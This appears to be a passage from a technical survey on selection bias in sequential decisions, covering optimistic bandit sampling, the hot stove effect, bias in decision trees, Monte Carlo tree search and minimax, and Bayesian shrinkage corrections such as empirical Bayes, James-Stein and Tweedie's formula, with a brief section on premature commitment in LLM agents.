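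Shin and colleagues show that UCB is an optimistic sampling rule, and that Thompson sampling is too with many common distributions and priors. They then simulated three options with normally distributed results, true values of 1, 2 and 3, and a standard deviation of 1. They ran each rule 10,000 times, with 200 samples per run. Under both UCB and Thompson sampling, the sample mean of every option was, on average, below its true value. The greedy rule gave a similar result.

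The bonus reduces this bias. When Nie and colleagues compared the greedy rule with a UCB method called lil'UCB, the bias in the best option's average soon approached zero under lil'UCB but leveled off under the greedy rule. The greedy rule sometimes settles permanently on an inferior option, which can happen only if the best option's average is too low at the time.

These runs all ended at a fixed time. The original lil'UCB, a method for finding the best option, also decides when to stop. It stops when one option has received more samples than a set multiple of all the others' combined, and it returns that option. Its rules for sampling, stopping and choosing all seem to favor options with high results, so the direction of the overall bias is not obvious. Shin and colleagues prove that the estimate for the returned option is too high on average, for any number of options and any parameter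 settings.

The proof again raises a single result of the returned option, say option A, and follows the consequences:

1. At any given time, A has at least as many samples as it had before the change, and every other option has at most as many.
2. A therefore reaches the required share of samples no later than before, so the algorithm stops no later.
3. None of the other options can overtake A and stop the run first, so the algorithm still returns A.
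4. The number of samples A needs in order to stop the run grows with the length of the run. Since the run is no longer than before, A finishes with no more samples than before.

The algorithm samples promising options more often, which on its own would push their averages down. But under its stopping rule, sampling these options more often makes the algorithm stop sooner, so a higher result never loses weight in the final estimate.

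In simulations with three options worth $g$, 0 and $-g$, the overestimate grew as $g$ increased from 1 to 5. When the amount of study is fixed, as in Smith and Winkler's examples, the overestimate instead shrinks as the options move apart. The algorithm needs fewer samples when the options are far apart, so its final average is noisier and more sensitive to the good results that ended the run. An agent that deliberates this way can almost always pick the best option and still overestimate its value.

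Shin and colleagues prove the same for only lil'UCB and a simpler procedure that samples the options in rotation until one leads by a set margin. They argue informally that it should be true of any sensible algorithm for finding the best option. If the results of the option it returns improve, a sensible algorithm should still return that option, and an efficient one should need fewer samples to do so. This argument is plausible, but whether the result extends to all such algorithms remains open.

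### Why errors about abandoned options persist

An agent that overestimates the option it chose can correct its estimate after taking the option and seeing what happens. But when an agent drops an option after a bad start, it stops the sampling that would have corrected its low first impression, so it never learns that the option was better than it seemed.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never again sit on a hot one, or on a cold one either. They show that people and organizations can come to seem averse to risk and resistant to change simply by repeating what has worked, although such behavior is usually attributed to character or culture. A learner who does this becomes biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially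 risky and novel ones. Risky options have more variable results, so they are more likely to do very badly at first, and novel options have no earlier successes to offset a bad first result.

The effect can occur even when the learner keeps sampling an option. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who takes fewer samples after a poor start, like a firm that hires mainly from one university but still takes a few graduates from another. In his main example, results have a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive and one more if it is negative.

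Suppose the first two samples average +1. Ten further samples with a mean of 0 dilute this to an expected final average of 1/6. If the first two average −1, the single extra sample brings the expected final average only to −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but bad starts are diluted less, so the final estimate is too low by 0.141 on average, and about 59% of learners' estimates end up below the true value. By the same calculation, the estimate of a learner who took no further samples after a bad start would be too low by about 0.24 on average.

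The bias in this example is proportional to the standard deviation of the results, which fits Denrell and March's point about risky options. With a standard deviation of 5, it is −0.705. Denrell also proves that, whether or not the results are normally distributed, the final average is too low whenever a higher first average leads to a larger second sample, and too high whenever it leads to a smaller one. Bayesian learners, who take the size of their sample into account, are right on average across the cases their prior describes, although most of them still end up with estimates that are too low.

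More time doesn't necessarily help. In an example from the companion paper by Shin and colleagues, option A is worth 0 and its results are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An agent samples A once. If the result lies between −1.96 and 1.96, the agent samples A forever, and otherwise it switches permanently to B. After 1,000 samples, the agent has sampled A about 950 times on average. But in one run out of twenty it has only one result for A, and that result is at least 1.96 away from A's true value. Those few runs give A's average a mean squared error of about 0.28, which further deliberation barely changes. This is no better than the average of three or four samples.

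The direction of the bias can also depend on whether we consider all options or only the abandoned ones. Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, describe a company that tests prototypes of an online service and accepts a prototype once its average revenue crosses an upper boundary. Because the company stops testing a prototype when its results are good, each prototype's average is too high overall. But the averages of the rejected prototypes are too low, so a manager who lowered them to correct for the overall bias would make the error larger.

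The +1 and −1 simulations show how both can be true. Suppose an agent accepts an option after the first +1 and rejects it after two −1s. If the option is worth 0, the average of its simulation results is 0.25 too high in expectation, but it is 1 too low whenever the agent rejects the option.

An agent can protect itself by responding less sharply to early results. Denrell and March find that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning makes a learner more willing to try risky and new options, but also makes it stick longer with options that really are poor. UCB methods make a similar tradeoff by design, using some samples on options that look bad because the agent knows little about them.

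### Premature commitment in language models

Agents built on large language models often lack this protection. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model delegate arithmetic questions to one of two peers, 50 times in a row. One peer answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the model saw each peer's record before every choice. In 30 runs per model, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 usually settled on one peer within a few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs they settled on the worse peer. A UCB rule on the same task mostly came to favor the better one.

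A difference of ten percentage points is hard to detect in 50 questions, so choosing the worse peer is understandable. But the models also rarely went back to check, which is more telling. Instructions didn't reliably fix this. In a harder task with several agents, prompting the models to balance exploration against exploitation often worked less well than picking peers at random.

Choi and colleagues recorded choices rather than beliefs, and there may be reasons for abandoning an option other than a bad first result. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that small accidental asymmetries can become stable preferences in language models, and warns that the order of options in a prompt can shape their output. A model may therefore neglect an option that never did badly. Its estimate of that option is then based on very little evidence but isn't necessarily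 too low.

Training can make early abandonment more common even as it improves average performance. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two small Qwen models on bandit problems, some by imitating a UCB rule and some by reinforcement learning. The trained models earned about as much reward as UCB and Thompson sampling, and much of the gain came from greedier behavior. They were also more likely than the untrained models to stop exploring too early and permanently abandon the best option. Some models trained to imitate UCB even outperformed it, by using variants that could drop an option after a few poor results. Over a short run, dropping options this quickly can raise average reward, because avoiding bad options gains more than abandoning good ones loses.

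## Selection inside decision trees and planning search

An agent that plans ahead faces a series of choices, and the value of an action today depends on what the agent will do later. A decision tree represents such a problem with two kinds of node. At a decision node, the agent picks a branch, so the node's value is that of its best branch. At a chance node, events outside the agent's control determine the branch, so the node's value is the average of its branches' values, weighted by their probabilities. The agent calculates these values backward, from the ends of the tree to the root.

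*Evaluation of multilevel decision trees* (Rogard, Gelman and Lu, 2007) uses the example of two methods for teaching mathematics. Each school district can adopt only one, and the better method differs between districts. In the tree, each district is a decision node, and a chance node at the root averages over the districts. The value of the tree is the national average test score if every district uses its better method.

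### Averaging removes the noise but not the bias

Suppose there are 100 districts, both methods are equally good everywhere, and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1. Within a district, the higher of the two estimates is too high by 0.56 on average, and its error has a standard deviation of 0.83. Averaging over the 100 districts cuts that standard deviation to 0.08, but the average is still expected to be 0.56 too high.

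In a single district, the higher estimate falls below the true value one time in four. The estimate for the whole tree almost never does, and about 95% of evaluations overestimate the tree's value by between 0.40 and 0.73. An agent that judged the estimate's accuracy only by its small random error would be confident in a number that is almost certainly too high.

The estimate can be this biased despite its precision because the agent is choosing among $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, complete plans, each of which assigns a method to every district. The error in any one plan's estimate is the average of 100 errors, so its standard deviation is only 0.1, but the agent picks the plan with the highest estimate. The bound of $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ standard deviations allows an overestimate of up to 1.18 here. The actual overestimate is about half that because the plans share many of the same estimates.

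Running more simulations in each district reduces the bias, but adding districts doesn't. If each estimate is the average of four simulations, the evaluation takes 800 simulations. The agent could instead use those 800 to study 25 districts with 16 simulations per method. The random error of the final average would still be 0.08, but the bias would halve to 0.28. Studying fewer districts has no drawback here because the districts are identical. If they differed, the agent would have to weigh the lower bias against the risk of studying unrepresentative districts.

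### One decision above another

When one decision leads directly to another, the agent in effect chooses once among all the end points. Two layers of two-way choices amount to one choice among four, and ten layers amount to one choice among 1,024. If the end points are equally good, the bias is 1.03 with two layers and about 3.25 with ten. The bias grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of layers.

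Chance nodes between the decisions slow this growth because they average out some of the noise that the next decision would select on. If each chance node has two equally likely branches, the bias is 0.56 after one layer of decisions, about 0.89 after two and 1.09 after three, and it levels off near 1.4. With 100 branches per chance node, the second layer adds less than 0.05, so nearly all the bias comes from the decisions closest to the ends of the tree, where the estimates are noisiest.

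### Two corrections for a sampled tree

Rogard and colleagues wanted to evaluate a tree from a modest number of samples. This is harder when some nodes take an average and others take a maximum, because the tree doesn't reduce to a single average or maximum. If every node took an average, the whole tree would reduce to one average, and a random sample of outcomes would give an unbiased estimate of it. A tree of decisions with known payoffs would also be easy to evaluate, because its value is the largest payoff.

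The natural estimate averages the results for each method in each district, takes the higher average, and then averages over districts. For two options with values $a$ and $b$, the maximum is

$$\max(a, b) = \frac{a+b}{2} + \frac{|a-b|}{2}.$$

The estimated midpoint is unbiased. All the bias comes from the estimated gap, because noise tends to make two similar options look further apart than they are.

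Rogard and colleagues first examine a correction that uses a parametric bootstrap. It calculates how large the overestimate would be if the estimated gap and noise level were the true ones, and subtracts that amount. The noise estimate is fairly reliable because it draws on all the districts, but each gap estimate depends on a few results from one district. If the two methods are equally good and the errors have standard deviation 1, the overestimate averages 0.56 and the correction removes only 0.23 of it on average, leaving 0.33. The correction is too small because the estimated gap is almost never zero, even though the true gap is, and a larger gap implies a smaller bias.

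Their other correction is a hierarchical Bayesian model, which uses data from all districts to estimate how much each method's results vary. It then pulls each district's average for a method toward that method's overall mean, more strongly when the district's data are noisy or when districts differ little.

Rogard and colleagues compared the estimates in simulations with 20 districts, two methods and three observations per method in each district. Both corrections reduced the natural estimate's bias by similar amounts. They conclude that the Bayesian estimate also has a lower variance. The bootstrap correction can't lower the variance, because it subtracts most where the estimated gap is smallest and so spreads the estimates further apart. But when the two methods were almost equal on average, the Bayesian model sometimes picked the worse method for a district more often than the natural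 estimate did. The tests favored the Bayesian model because the simulated data followed exactly the distributions it assumed.

The 2007 paper and Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper were written independently. Gelman writes in *The optimizer's curse* that the 2007 paper has been cited only three times in about twenty years.

### When a higher maximum is real

The Bayesian estimate of the tree's value is the expected value of whichever method is truly better in each district. This is appropriate if each district will learn which method is better, as the planned national study in the example is meant to ensure. A district that must choose now can expect only the higher of its two posterior means, which is usually less.

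*Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020) illustrates the difference with two rooms, one containing two boxes of money and the other five. The agent picks a room and then opens one box. The rooms are equally good if it can't look inside the boxes first, but the room with five is better if it can peek into every box after entering. If the amounts are normally distributed around $10 with a standard deviation of $1, the small room is worth $10.56 with peeking and the large one $11.16.

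The arithmetic is the same as for expected disappointment, but here the gain is real because the agent sees the true amounts. If every box held exactly $10 and peeking gave readings with a random error of $1, the agent would expect the same $10.56 or $11.16 but receive $10. A planner therefore shouldn't remove every increase that comes from taking a maximum, because some of it can reflect the benefit of deciding later with better information. Sezener and Dayan prove that if the agent can make only a limited number of further computations before acting, the value lies between those for no peeking and full peeking.

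### How Monte Carlo tree search builds its estimates

A program that plans many moves ahead can't write out the whole tree, so it has to decide which parts to build. Monte Carlo tree search does this one simulation at a time. Each simulation has four steps:

1. **Selection.** The program starts at the current position and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position it hasn't stored yet.
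2. **Expansion.** It adds that position to the tree as a new node.
3. **Evaluation.** It estimates the new position's value, for instance by playing random moves to the end of the game or by applying a learned evaluation function.
4. **Backup.** It uses the result to update the value of every node on the path back to the root.

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe the most popular version, called UCT, which applies a UCB rule at every node. In position $s$ it selects the move $a$ with the highest

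$$\bar Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}.$$

Here $\bar Q(s,a)$ is the average result of the simulations that tried move $a$ in position $s$, $N(s,a)$ is the number of those simulations, $N(s)$ is the number that passed through $s$, and the constant $c$ sets how much the program explores. When the budget runs out, the program plays the root move with the highest average.

UCT sets a node's value to the mean of all the results that have passed through it. This avoids selecting the luckiest estimate but biases the value downward, because the mean includes early tries of worse moves. Suppose a position has one move worth 1 and another worth 0, and the evaluations are exact. The position is worth 1, because the player can choose the better move. If the search tries each move ten times before it settles on the better one, the node's average is 0.5 after 20 simulations, 0.9 after 100 and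 0.99 after 1,000.

Under this rule, every visit to a poor move lowers the value of the positions above it. Coulom (2006), in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, observes that the best way to allocate simulations therefore depends on where in the tree the program is. When choosing between two moves with equally variable results at the root, it should simulate both equally often, but inside the tree, where the aim is to value a position accurately, it should simulate the better move more.

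### Maximum, average and rules in between

Coulom measured both kinds of error in Crazy Stone, his program for Go on a 9×9 board. He took 1,500 positions from games the program played against itself, searched each with 524,288 simulations, and recorded the estimates along the way. The table gives the mean error in points of the final score. A positive number is an overestimate.

| Simulations | Average | Maximum | Coulom's mixed rule |
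|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −3.32 | +37.00 | −1.43 |
| 1,024 | −4.86 | +7.91 | +0.13 |
| 8,192 | −0.62 | +1.47 | +0.32 |
| 65,536 | −0.50 | +0.23 | +0.01 |
| 262,144 | −0.58 | +0.25 | −0.02 |

With 128 simulations spread over dozens of moves, the maximum overestimates the position by almost half the board. The average underestimates it at every simulation count, but has the lower mean squared error up to 32,768 simulations, after which the maximum does.

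Coulom also tried using the value of the most-simulated move instead of the highest value. At 128 simulations, this reduced the overestimate only from 37.0 to 35.3 points. The search usually gives a move more simulations because its results look good, so the number of simulations also depends on luck.

The mixed rule combines the best move's value with the node's overall average. At nodes with up to about 1,300 simulations, the overall average has the same weight as 162 simulations of the best move. A best move with 50 simulations gets about a quarter of the weight, and one with 1,000 gets 86%. Coulom found the rule by trial and error, and his test somewhat favored it because the "true" value in each comparison was the rule's own estimate after twice as many simulations. The test therefore couldn't detect an error that persisted when the number of simulations doubled.

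Later researchers looked for a simpler rule between the two extremes. *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2019) and *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) propose the power mean,

$$\left(\sum_a \frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)}\, \bar Q(s,a)^p\right)^{1/p},$$

for values that are not negative. With $p = 1$ it is the ordinary average, and as $p$ grows it approaches the maximum. Suppose 80 simulations of one move average 0.6 and 20 simulations of another average 0.2. The node's value is 0.52 for $p = 1$, 0.54 for $p = 2$ and 0.58 for $p = 8$, while the maximum is 0.6.

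Tran, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT*, prove that with suitable exploration settings and a fixed planning depth, the expected error at the root shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of simulations. The result covers every fixed finite $p$ from 1 upward, so it doesn't identify which $p$ gives the smallest bias for a limited budget. Their method also stores a state only once if several routes reach it after the same number of steps. Each estimate then uses more simulations, which reduces the noise in the estimates that the maximum is taken over. Merging visits from different depths would pool more data but can introduce another bias, because a state's value depends on how many steps remain.

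### Searching against an opponent

In a two-player game, the opponent's choices are also decision nodes. Minimax search assumes that the agent picks the move with the highest value and the opponent picks the reply with the lowest. Taking the maximum tends to select overestimates and taking the minimum tends to select underestimates, so the two biases partly offset.

Suppose the agent has two moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and the four resulting positions are equally good. If the evaluations have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1, taking the minimum over replies makes each move look 0.56 worse than it is, on average. Taking the maximum over the two moves then raises the average error to −0.10. With ten moves and ten replies to each, the minimum gives an average error of −1.54, and the maximum raises it only to about −0.7. The step nearest the ends of the tree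 has more influence because it is applied directly to the noisy evaluations.

Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, in *Search Versus Knowledge*, tested this in a real chess endgame where White has a king and rook against Black's lone king. They took the exact number of moves to checkmate for every position from a database, added symmetric random errors, and searched up to 32 half-moves deep. The added errors averaged zero, but the search produced values that were too optimistic for White, who made the choice at the lowest level. Most of the bias appeared in the first step of the search, and Black's choices higher up did not undo it. White usually has many more moves to choose from than Black, which probably contributed.

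Searching deeper didn't seem to improve the evaluations, and often seemed to make them worse. But the bias in the evaluations was nearly the same for all positions, so it hardly affected the order of the moves. Once Sadikov and colleagues subtracted this bias, the remaining errors fell sharply with depth, provided the initial errors had a standard deviation below about three moves. White's play also improved with depth, up to a limit that depended on the initial errors.

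This depends on searching every branch to the same depth. Sadikov and colleagues leave open what happens if some branches end with White's choice and others with Black's, which is common when a program searches selectively. In the simplest case, a branch that ends with the agent's own two-way choice looks 0.56 standard deviations too good, and one that ends with the opponent's looks 0.56 too bad. Two equally good moves would appear more than one standard deviation apart.

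### When looking further ahead makes choices worse

Around 1980, Beal and Nau found simple mathematical games in which deeper minimax search leads to worse decisions, an effect known as lookahead pathology. For example, suppose all ten of the opponent's possible replies lead to positions that are won for the agent, and an evaluation function has an independent 10% chance of misjudging any position. If the agent evaluates the current position directly, it is wrong 10% of the time. But if it evaluates the positions after the ten replies and takes the minimum, a single mistake makes the current position look lost, which happens 65% of the time.

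Chess programs nonetheless play better when they search deeper. One explanation is that neighboring positions in real games tend to have similar values, a similarity missing from the early models. Pearl suggested another explanation, that real games contain many traps that end the game early and are easy to evaluate. The endgame that Sadikov and colleagues studied has both features, yet the searched values still drifted from the truth, so they point to the shared bias as the explanation instead.

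The effect also occurs outside invented games. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found it in some situations in chess endgames, a modified form of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle with no opponent. It is strongest when players have many moves, nearby positions differ a lot in value, and the evaluation function has few distinct values. *Thinking Too Much* calls it a practical problem for route planning by a single agent.

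In *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited*, Nau (1983) treated each evaluation as a probability of winning and passed combined probabilities up the tree instead of minimums and maximums. In simulations, this avoided the pathology in games where minimax showed it, and chose moves about as well as minimax in games where it didn't.

Averaging can also cause errors when evaluations contain no noise. Nguyen and Ramanujan study artificial games in which every position is a win or a loss. In the most extreme version, each player who can win has exactly one move that keeps the win. Suppose there are two moves per turn, and the agent compares its winning move with its losing one by the share of positions at a given depth that are wins for it. Two half-moves into the game, the shares are 100% and 50%. After four they are 75% and 62.5%, and after six about 69% and 66%. A search that explores broadly and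 averages everything it finds therefore gives both moves nearly equal values. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that with a high enough exploration constant, this makes UCT's decisions worse as its search budget grows, even if it evaluates every position perfectly.

In Nguyen and Ramanujan's experiments, the effect appeared in the harshest games at every exploration constant they tried, including values much lower than the theorem requires. It almost disappeared when a wrong move lost only half the time. They estimate that in 40 to 50% of sampled chess positions, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move change the outcome. But chess also has more forgiving positions, and it is still unknown whether UCT behaves this way in real games. Nguyen and Ramanujan advise users to plot the quality of UCT's decisions against the search budget before relying on it in a new domain.

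## Correcting estimates by Bayesian shrinkage

How much an agent should lower the winning estimate to correct for the optimizer's curse depends on how many options there are, how noisy the estimates are and how far apart the true values lie, so no fixed discount works in every case. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler propose a more general remedy, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The agent treats each value estimate as evidence about the true value, combines it with a prior over true values using Bayes' rule, and ranks the options by posterior mean. This also requires an error model, which describes how far an estimate is likely to fall from the true value.

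### How far to move an estimate

Suppose the prior is normal with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the errors are normal with variance $\sigma^2$ and independent across options. Bayes' rule then gives

$$E[v_i \mid \hat v_i] = m + w\,(\hat v_i - m), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

In shrinkage, the agent moves an estimate toward the prior mean, keeping only a fraction $w$ of the original distance between them. This fraction is $w = \tau^2/(\tau^2 + \sigma^2)$, where $\tau^2 + \sigma^2$ is the variance of the estimates across many options and $\tau^2$ is the part that comes from real differences in value.

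Suppose a company's projects are worth $10 million on average, with a standard deviation of $3 million, and a study values a new project at $16 million. If the study's errors have a standard deviation of $1 million, the study's estimate gets a weight of 0.9 and the posterior mean is $15.4 million. The posterior mean falls to $13 million if the errors have a standard deviation of $3 million, and to $11.2 million if they have a standard deviation of $6 million.

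The formula for simulated plans, $(s+1)/(n+2)$, has the same structure. It moves the raw success rate, $s/n$, toward 1/2 and gives the raw rate a weight of $n/(n+2)$, which is 0.67 after four simulations and 0.95 after forty.

### Why the expected disappointment is zero

Let $D$ stand for everything the agent has observed, and let $\tilde v_i = E[v_i \mid D]$ be the posterior mean of option $i$. The agent chooses option $c$ by some rule that depends only on $D$. Once $D$ is fixed, $c$ is fixed too, so

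$$E[v_c \mid D] = \tilde v_c,$$

$$E[\tilde v_c - v_c] = E\big[\tilde v_c - E[v_c \mid D]\big] = 0.$$

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives this proof for an agent that takes the option with the highest posterior mean. The argument also works for any other rule based on the evidence, even taking the worst-looking option, but it requires the prior and the error model to be right.

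The proof also puts no restriction on how the agent collected $D$, as long as its decisions about where to look and when to stop depended only on what it had already seen. The posterior mean therefore corrects for the biases of selective deliberation as well. Take the agent that simulates a plan until it first succeeds, and suppose that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. The plans it meets are worth 0.5 on average. The raw success rate at the end averages $\pi^2/6 - 1$, or about 0.64, so it is too high. The first success comes on simulation $n$ with probability $1/(n(n+1))$, and the posterior mean is then $2/(n+2)$, so its average is

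$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n(n+1)} \cdot \frac{2}{n+2} = \frac12.$$

The agent gets the right average without making any adjustment for its stopping rule.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) studies product experiments at Meta. It proves that if a company tests many changes and launches those whose results pass a threshold, the posterior for a launched change is the same as it would have been without the threshold. The result already determines whether the change passes, so learning that it passed adds no information. But if the company tests a single change several times and looks only at the tests that passed, the estimate needs a further correction because it leaves out the evidence from the failed tests.

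Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean also does at least as well on average as any other rule. Under any rule, the average true value of the chosen option equals the average of its posterior mean $\tilde v_c$, and always taking the highest $\tilde v_i$ makes that average as large as possible. When some estimates are noisier than others, the option with the highest posterior mean may not be the one with the highest raw estimate.

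### Three options, with and without shrinkage

Suppose there are three options, the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the errors are normal with variance 1, so each estimate has variance 2. The highest of three standard normal draws averages 0.85, so the highest estimate averages $0.85 \times \sqrt 2$, or about 1.20. Shrinkage halves each estimate, so the posterior mean of that option averages 0.60, which is also the average of its true value. An agent that took the estimates at face value would on average expect twice the value it gets.

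Shrinkage doesn't change the choice here. If the estimates are 1.8, 0.4 and −0.7, the posterior means are 0.9, 0.2 and −0.35, in the same order. Shrinkage therefore gives the agent a better idea of what to expect, but doesn't improve its decision. An agent that knew all three true values would get 0.85 on average, so noisy estimates still reduce the value of the choice by 0.25.

The table shows what happens with three options when the error variance changes and the prior stays the same.

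| Error variance | Weight $w$ | Average of the best face value | Average true value of the chosen option | Overestimate at face value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.89 | 0.38 | 1.51 |

The average posterior mean matches the fourth column in every row. As the estimates get noisier, the winner looks better and is actually worse.

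For $K$ options, the overestimate at face value is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws multiplied by $\sigma^2/\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$. If true values really are widely spread, the overestimate is small because the errors rarely decide which option wins. With a prior standard deviation ten times that of the errors, the overestimate for three options falls from 0.85 to 0.08 error standard deviations. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* raises the puzzle of how posterior means can be free of the curse when face values are not, even though a very wide prior puts the weight close to 1 and makes the two almost the same. The small overestimate resolves this, since the face values are then nearly free of the curse too. But if the agent assumes a wide prior only because it knows little, most of the bias can remain.

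The posterior mean is right on average over all the decisions that the prior describes, but not for every set of true values. If all three options are worth 0, the chosen one's posterior mean averages 0.42, which is too high. If all three are worth 2, it averages 1.42, which is too low. These errors cancel over the whole prior. In a passage quoted in a comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Smith and Winkler defend the posterior mean as "proper conditioning", since the agent knows the estimates when it decides but not the true values.

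### Learning the prior from the options themselves

An agent that has little idea beforehand what its options are worth can use its estimates of their values to estimate the prior. The average of these estimates indicates the prior mean, and their variance should be about $\tau^2 + \sigma^2$, the prior variance plus the error variance. Suppose twenty estimates have a mean of 10 and a variance of 13, and the agent knows that the error variance is 4. It then estimates $\tau^2$ as 13 − 4 = 9, so it multiplies each estimate's deviation from the mean by 9/13. The corrected value of an option estimated at 17 is about 14.8. If the estimates vary no more than their errors would explain, the estimated prior variance is zero and the agent has no evidence that the options differ in value.

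This method is called empirical Bayes. A hierarchical model gives the unknown prior mean and variance a prior of their own. *The optimizer's curse* notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and the later one by Rogard and colleagues both use such models. In Smith and Winkler's version, each estimate shrinks toward a weighted average of the agent's initial guess and the mean of all the estimates.

For example, suppose the options' true values vary around a common mean with variance 1, the agent's initial guess for that mean is 0, also with variance 1, and the estimates' errors have variance 1. If the three estimates are 3, 2 and 1, their average is 2, so the agent raises its guess for the common mean to 1.2 and corrects the top estimate to 2.1, halfway between 1.2 and 3. If the estimates are 3, −1 and −2, the guess stays at 0 and the agent corrects the top estimate further, to 1.5, because the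 other options look worse.

Empirical Bayes uses the same data to set the prior and then to update it. In *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) argue that its error bars are too narrow because it treats the estimated prior as if it were known. They prefer I. J. Good's view that empirical Bayes approximates a hierarchical model. The approximation works well with many groups of data but can fail badly with few.

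An agent that estimates the prior variance from only a few options can get it badly wrong. In the three-option example, suppose the agent knows the error variance is 1 but has to estimate the prior variance, which is also 1. In about 39% of decisions, the three estimates would vary less than errors alone would make them vary on average. The agent would then conclude that the options don't differ and give them all the same value. With 100 options, the estimated prior variance would usually be within about 0.3 of the truth.

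An agent can avoid using the data twice by learning the prior from earlier decisions. Mudd and colleagues do this at Meta by estimating the prior variance from a curated collection of past experiments and applying it to new ones.

### James and Stein's estimator

Shrinkage can improve accuracy even if no prior describes the true values. Charles Stein discovered this in the 1950s, and in 1961 he and Willard James published a simple formula. For $K$ options whose estimates have independent normal errors with variance $\sigma^2$, it replaces each estimate with

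$$m + \left(1 - \frac{(K-2)\,\sigma^2}{\sum_j (\hat v_j - m)^2}\right)(\hat v_i - m),$$

where $m$ is any fixed number the agent picks in advance. The large bracket plays the part of the weight $w$. If the true values do come from a normal prior with mean $m$, its average is exactly $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$.

When there are at least three options, these new values have a lower expected total squared error across all options than the face values, for any set of true values and any choice of $m$. The gain is greatest when the true values are close to $m$. With ten options all worth exactly $m$, and an error variance of 1, the expected total falls from 10 to 2.

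The guarantee covers total squared error across all options, but an agent cares mainly about the option it will take. Efron (2019) distinguishes accuracy for the whole set from inference about individual members. Suppose nine options are worth 0, a tenth is worth 5, and the agent shrinks its estimates toward 0. The expected total squared error falls from 10 to about 8. For the tenth option alone, the expected squared error rises from 1 to about 2.7, and the agent underestimates the option's value by about 1.2 on average. The agent almost always picks this option, so shrinkage turns an almost unbiased estimate of its choice into a clear underestimate.

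### Tweedie's formula

The trouble in that example is that a single weight applies to every option. If most options are nearly worthless and a few are very good, the agent should shrink a middling estimate heavily and an extreme one only slightly. Tweedie's formula achieves this without assuming a particular shape for the prior. Let $f$ be the density of the estimates, meaning the curve that a histogram of very many estimates would approach. If errors are normal with variance $\sigma^2$, then

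$$E[v_i \mid \hat v_i] = \hat v_i + \sigma^2\, \frac{d}{d\hat v_i} \log f(\hat v_i).$$

To derive it, write $g$ for the unknown prior density and $\varphi$ for the density of the errors. The density of estimates at a point $x$ adds up the ways of getting there from each true value:

$$f(x) = \int \varphi(x - v)\, g(v)\, dv.$$

The slope of a normal density satisfies $\varphi'(x-v) = -\frac{x-v}{\sigma^2}\,\varphi(x-v)$. Differentiating $f$ and dividing by $f(x)$ therefore gives

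$$\frac{f'(x)}{f(x)} = \frac{E[v \mid x] - x}{\sigma^2},$$

and rearranging gives the formula. The prior has disappeared, and what remains is a property of the estimates, which the agent can see.

Where higher estimates are rarer, the slope is negative and the correction is downward. A high estimate is then more likely to come from a slightly worse option that was overestimated than from a better option that was underestimated, because the slightly worse options are more common. If $f$ is normal, the formula reduces to the one with the single weight $w$.

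Suppose 90% of options are worth exactly 0 and the rest have normally distributed values with mean 0 and variance 9, while the errors have variance 1. The true values then have a variance of 0.9, so using a normal prior with the same mean and variance would multiply every estimate by 0.47.

| Value estimate | Corrected with a single weight | Corrected with Tweedie's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
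| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 4.5 |

An estimate of 2 is probably a lucky zero, but an estimate of 5 almost certainly belongs to one of the few good options.

Robbins reported the formula in 1956 and credited it to Tweedie, although *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Estimation on Heterogeneous Data* (2020) traces it to work by Dyson in 1926 and Eddington in 1940. In *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), Efron proposed it as a correction for selection bias in studies that produce many estimates at once, where the largest few are likely to be much too high. One such study compared gene activity in 52 prostate cancer patients and 50 healthy people. *Two Modeling Strategies for Empirical Bayes Estimation* (2014) reports that the gene with the largest difference scored 5.29, in units of the error's standard deviation, and that Tweedie's formula reduced this to 4.09.

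Genetic studies often use another correction, which adjusts each estimate separately for having passed a threshold. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* notes that this method in effect makes no use of the other estimates, whereas Tweedie's formula uses them to infer how common large effects are.

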